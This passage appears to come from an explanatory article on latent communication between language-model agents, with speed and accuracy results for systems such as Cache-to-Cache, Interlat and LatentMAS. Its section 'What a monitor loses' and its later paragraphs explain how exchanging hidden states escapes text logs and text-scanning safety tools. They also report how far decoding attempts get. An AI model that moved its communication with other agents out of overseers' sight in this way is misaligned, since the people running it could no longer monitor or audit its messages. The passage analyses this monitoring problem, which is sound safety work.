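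Fu and colleagues found that when one small model wrote an analysis for another, answering a question took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing. With Cache-to-Cache, answering took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fuser.

The time saved comes from not writing text that people could read. Interlat shows the trade-off most clearly. Its full-length messages come from a planner that writes out a plan an engineer can read, but each message takes 9.19 seconds to produce. The trained sender produces eight vectors in 0.20 seconds without writing a plan.

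Shortening the messages also made them much less useful. With eight vectors, the fastest version, the receiver succeeded 66.4% of the time on familiar tasks, compared with 62.1% without a message. On unfamiliar tasks it succeeded 60.5% of the time, slightly less often than without a message, though the difference is within the variation between runs.

### What a monitor loses

Written messages are an imperfect record of why a model did something. Most of its computation takes place in hidden states even when it writes, and the text may leave out what led to a decision. Language drift can also change what its words mean. But when two models communicate only through text, a transcript contains everything they sent each other. If they exchange caches, a log of their written output leaves out that part of their communication.

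Yu and colleagues gave LatentMAS an AIME problem about rectangular boxes inside a sphere. The solver had the question in its instructions, but it began to work on a tetrahedron and ended with a string of unrelated words. In a text team, an engineer could search the earlier messages for the first mention of a tetrahedron, but the earlier agents in LatentMAS had written nothing. Yu and colleagues blame the failure on the model's lack of training in interpreting another agent's cache.

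Some researchers have tried to read latent messages. Zou and colleagues added a debugging mode that converts an agent's latent steps into text. They also compared the hidden states with the embeddings of written answers to 300 medical questions and found that the two occupied nearly the same region. This overlap suggests that the hidden states and the answers have related content, but it doesn't show what any particular message means. Du and colleagues plotted their messages and found that they grouped by task, so an observer could perhaps tell which task a message concerned but not what instructions it contained for the receiver.

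Wu and colleagues tried to decode LMNet's messages while it solved a school arithmetic problem. The vectors that entered the intermediate copies didn't correspond to any readable text, and when the researchers forced them into words, the words weren't English. The copies' outputs were easier to interpret, probably because all the copies share weights with the one that writes the final answer. One early copy's output already gave the correct answer, 18.

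However, Wu and colleagues obtained these readable outputs by disconnecting the later layers and letting each copy write its own text. The outputs therefore show what a copy would have written if it had been the last one in the network, but not what the next layer took from the vectors the copy actually sent. They examined only one problem in this way.

Like human readers, safety tools that scan text have difficulty interpreting hidden states. Du and colleagues warn that models could in theory use latent messages to get around such tools, and that unreadable messages make monitoring and failure analysis harder. They did not train or test their system on harmful instructions, so their results don't show how likely such evasion is. For now, latent communication is an option mainly for developers and people who run open models, because customers who reach a model only through a company's text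 interface can't extract its hidden states.

An engineer could test a decoded message by sending it to the receiver in place of the vectors and checking whether the receiver behaves the same way, much like the belief-matching method for neuralese. Interlat's full-length messages allow a rough version of this test because each one comes with a written plan. Receivers that got the plan succeeded in 64.3% of familiar tasks, compared with 70.5% for those that got the vectors. A monitor that read every plan might therefore miss some of the information the receiver got from the vectors.
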